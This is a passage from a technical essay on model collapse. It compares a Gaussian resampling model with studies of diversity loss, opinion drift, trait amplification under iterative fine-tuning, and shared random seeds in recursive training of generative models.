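The Gaussian loop follows its sampling and fitting formulas exactly, but a trained network adds errors. Gilestro measured these errors by running trained networks on data with known frequencies and comparing their loss of diversity with that of the Wright–Fisher model, which is pure resampling.

Recurrent and feedforward sequence generators smoothed the data by giving some probability to items they had never seen, and collapsed more slowly than expected from resampling. An image autoencoder sharpened the data by favouring its most common outputs, and collapsed faster. It started with 30 kinds of image, handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, and after fifteen generations produced only one kind. Gilestro ran four replicates.

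Gilestro could reproduce sharpening by adding a temperature to the resampling model, and smoothing by adding mutation towards a fixed prior distribution. Sharpening corresponds to the factor λ < 1 in the Gaussian loop. If smoothing only widened the curve, adding δσ₀² to the variance in each generation, the expected variance under maximum likelihood would level off at nδσ₀² instead of going to zero. The mean would never settle, because its steps would no longer shrink to zero. Mutation towards a fixed prior differs because it also pulls every run towards the same place.

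Smoothing also makes diversity harder to measure. A smoothing network can retain every kind of item but in the wrong proportions, so counting the surviving kinds overstates how well it preserves the true distribution. Gilestro therefore used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model for these networks.

### Political lean and personality traits

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tracked diversity and opinion over 20 generations, with five random seeds. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 posts from a growing pool of human and generated text. For the political experiment, they used tweets by US senators and varied the share of tweets drawn from the left-wing half of the dataset between 0 and 100%.

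The proportion of neutral tweets rose and the proportions at both extremes fell, which is contraction. The average also moved, in a direction that depended on where it started. Strong leanings to either side became weaker, a moderate left lean became stronger, and a moderate right lean became a left lean. All of this would fit a pull towards a point somewhat left of neutral, and a martingale would show no such pull. Kovač and colleagues measured the spread of opinion and its average, but not the distance between runs with different seeds.

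Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closer to the multi-run test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", and fine-tuned each new model on its predecessor's responses. Another language model scored the trait and the coherence of the text from 1 to 100. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents instead of chat responses, only 12 of 270 trials met the paper's criterion for amplification.

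Roe and colleagues then took cases where a trait had grown and reran them ten times, with the same seed model and settings but new random seeds. The rise recurred in five of ten reruns for sycophancy and in none for "lucky". Chance therefore had a large effect on how a run turned out, as in the Gaussian loop. However, they had selected these cases because the trait had grown, so some weakening in the reruns would be expected from chance alone.

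If trait strength were a martingale, gains in some reruns would balance losses in others. But in the "lucky" reruns the trait faded or held steady, which suggests that it tends to weaken. Each cycle retrained the initial model, which lacked the trait, on a few dozen examples from the previous cycle, and such a small sample may not fully transmit the trait.

Sample size had the effect the Gaussian model predicts. Traits grew only in isolated cases, with about 30 or 40 examples per cycle, and remained fairly constant with 250 or 1,000. When a trait grew under fine-tuning, the text usually became less coherent, and one such model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

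Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one set of responses to another, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's responses as the preferred set and the initial model's as the rejected set, so each cycle pushed the model further from where it started. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, traits grew across a wide range of settings. In many of these runs, the variety of possible continuations at first increased along with the trait. The models were then moving without contracting, which the Gaussian loop cannot do in a typical run. When every cycle restarted from the initial weights, most of the growth disappeared.

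### When a run repeats its random draws

In the Gaussian loop, every generation uses fresh random draws. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that software settings can prevent this in language models. vLLM, a program that runs these models, can give every request in a batch the same random seed. All requests then use the same random numbers at each step, and if the seed stays fixed, the next generation reuses the same numbers.

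Liu and Han retrained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share started at 0.98 or higher in all cases. After three generations, it depended on the seeds.

| | New draws in each generation | Same draws in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws for each request | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Draws shared by all requests | 0.955 | 0.152 |

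Averaging over many independent texts keeps the sampling error of one generation small, and fresh draws make the errors of different generations partly cancel. Sharing a seed across texts removes the first effect, and repeating seeds across generations removes the second. Without either, the model learns the phrases that the draws happened to favour, and the same draws then favour those phrases even more. Eventually one phrase appeared in every text. A single run would have shown steady movement in one direction, even though the phrase came from the seed rather than from any property of human language.

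In the Gaussian loop, reusing the same random draws makes the sampling errors go in the same direction every generation. Suppose n = 100 and the reused standard normal draws happen to average 0.1 and multiply the variance by 0.86 each generation. After ten generations, the mean has moved 0.73σ₀ to the right and the variance has fallen to 0.22σ₀². With fresh draws, the root-mean-square displacement would be 0.32σ₀ and the typical variance about 0.90σ₀².

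Liu and Han found the same pattern of shared seeds in the published code of Kazdan and colleagues. In one released dataset for the largest Gemma 2 model, three quarters of the rows are texts that each occur 54 to 60 times. If the other rows are all different, averages over the dataset are about as noisy as averages over a sample one fortieth the size. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much this contributed to the reported collapse.

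With independent seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly over the generations tested. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but a measure of word variety alone would not have detected this because their share of unique phrases remained high. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up producing long strings of brackets and punctuation that rarely repeated exactly.

Liu and Han also tracked the centre of the embeddings in a pool of text from three models. It moved about as far with independent seeds as with repeated ones. These are distances from the starting point in single runs, so they don't show whether the centres moved in the same direction.

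| Study | Runs from one starting point | Measure of variety | Measure of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, TinyStories | 5 | Entropy of predictions | Change between consecutive generations |
| Gilestro, image autoencoder | 4 | Kinds of digit still produced | None |
| Kovač and colleagues | 5 | Semantic diversity, range of opinion | Average political lean |
| Roe and colleagues, reruns | 10 | Only indirectly, through coherence | Trait strength in each rerun |
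| Liu and Han | Mostly 1 | Share of unique phrases | Distance of the embedding centre from the start |

### Objections from realistic training

One objection is that networks make consistent errors unrelated to sample size. Shumailov and colleagues argued that without sampling error, a model's limited ability to represent the data would matter only in the first generation, because later generations would copy a distribution the model can already represent. This assumes a learner that copies such a distribution exactly. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncation, the error from cutting the diffusion process short, is enough to cause progressive drift, because it distorts the output again in every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues saw something similar in a series of StyleGAN2 image generators, where cross-hatched artefacts grew stronger with each generation.

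Such errors can easily outweigh the random wandering. If a consistent bias moves the mean by bσ₀ per generation, the shift after k generations is bkσ₀, while random wandering covers about σ₀√(k/n) early on. The bias overtakes the wandering after about 1/(b²n) generations. For a bias of 1% of σ₀, this takes 100 generations with 100 points but only one with 10,000. The objection therefore holds against the claim that large models move without a preferred direction. It doesn't show that the contraction disappears, since sharpening speeds contraction up and smoothing only sometimes prevents it.

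Developers also filter their data, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not include this step. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let models filter their outputs by their own confidence, and prove that this can prevent collapse under their assumptions. In the Gaussian loop, keeping only the most probable draws would make the variance shrink faster. A confidence filter can help only if low confidence indicates error and not just rarity.

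A filter can also preserve the variety of a model's output without preserving all of its abilities. *No Model Required* (2026) compares three filters over six generations of fine-tuning. A filter based on the entropy of the text prevented contraction by maintaining diversity, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, fell from 0.729 to about 0.65 with all three filters. Scores on two other tests, of general knowledge and arithmetic, did not decline significantly.

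Human data is the most effective safeguard, and the Gaussian loop predicts that fresh real data will stop the collapse. In Zhang's GPT-2 experiment, 10% real data kept perplexity near its starting value for ten generations. Entropy at first fell faster than in the open loop, then partly recovered. Gilestro's autoencoder kept all 30 kinds of digit with about 10% real data, twice the share that was enough in the pure resampling simulation. Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening. In one of Kovač and colleagues' Twitter datasets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added posts were synthetic, and the losses levelled off once at least half were synthetic.

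Synthetic data can still do harm when mixed with real data. Kazdan and colleagues found that with at most 1,024 real examples, adding about as many synthetic ones slightly improved the test loss of a Gemma 2 model. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the loss worse. A fixed bias in the synthetic data would explain this, because synthetic examples help only while their bias is smaller than the sampling error of the real ones.

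Finally, a developer who notices the damage can discard a bad model and return to an earlier one. But validation perplexity can miss the damage. Among Zhang's GPT-2 models, generation 2 had better validation perplexity than generation 0, although its entropy was 24% lower. Waiting also makes repair harder. In one TinyStories run, brief retraining with 0.5% real data brought the generation 4 model to a perplexity of 57 but the generation 8 model only to 124. Longer retraining with 10% real data brought both below 39.

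If the developer instead selects using a large enough set of held-out real data and a measure that is sensitive to variety, selection acts as an outside data source and pulls each generation back towards the original. Agreement among models is not a substitute for real data: in a simulation by Gilestro, 60 agents scored only on agreement converged on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro notes that this result is built into the scoring rule.

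Copying the best model into several lineages also makes them more alike, and so does training them on one another's output. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies the second case. If several Gaussian runs pooled all their samples, every run would fit the same data and have the same mean. That mean would still wander by chance, but because all the runs would move together, comparing them would make the movement look like a systematic push. The multi-run test therefore works only if the runs share no data after the start.

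### Which predictions survive

Of the Gaussian loop's predictions, contraction holds up best, though the exact rate does not. Language models and image generators lose variety when they learn mainly from their own output, and real data slow or stop the loss. The order in which entropy and test loss change also fits the Gaussian loop. Larger samples help as predicted when chance is the main source of error, as in the reruns by Roe and colleagues, but they do not remove a consistent bias.

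Trained generative models do not always wander without a preferred direction. Political lean, visual artefacts and traits under preference optimisation all moved systematically. Runs also differ randomly, but nobody has shown that these differences grow as contraction proceeds and then level off, or that their final distribution has the heavy tails of the Gaussian loop. Zhang and Kovač and colleagues each have five runs per condition. If they kept the generated texts, they could do a first test by computing the distance between runs at every generation, without training another model.
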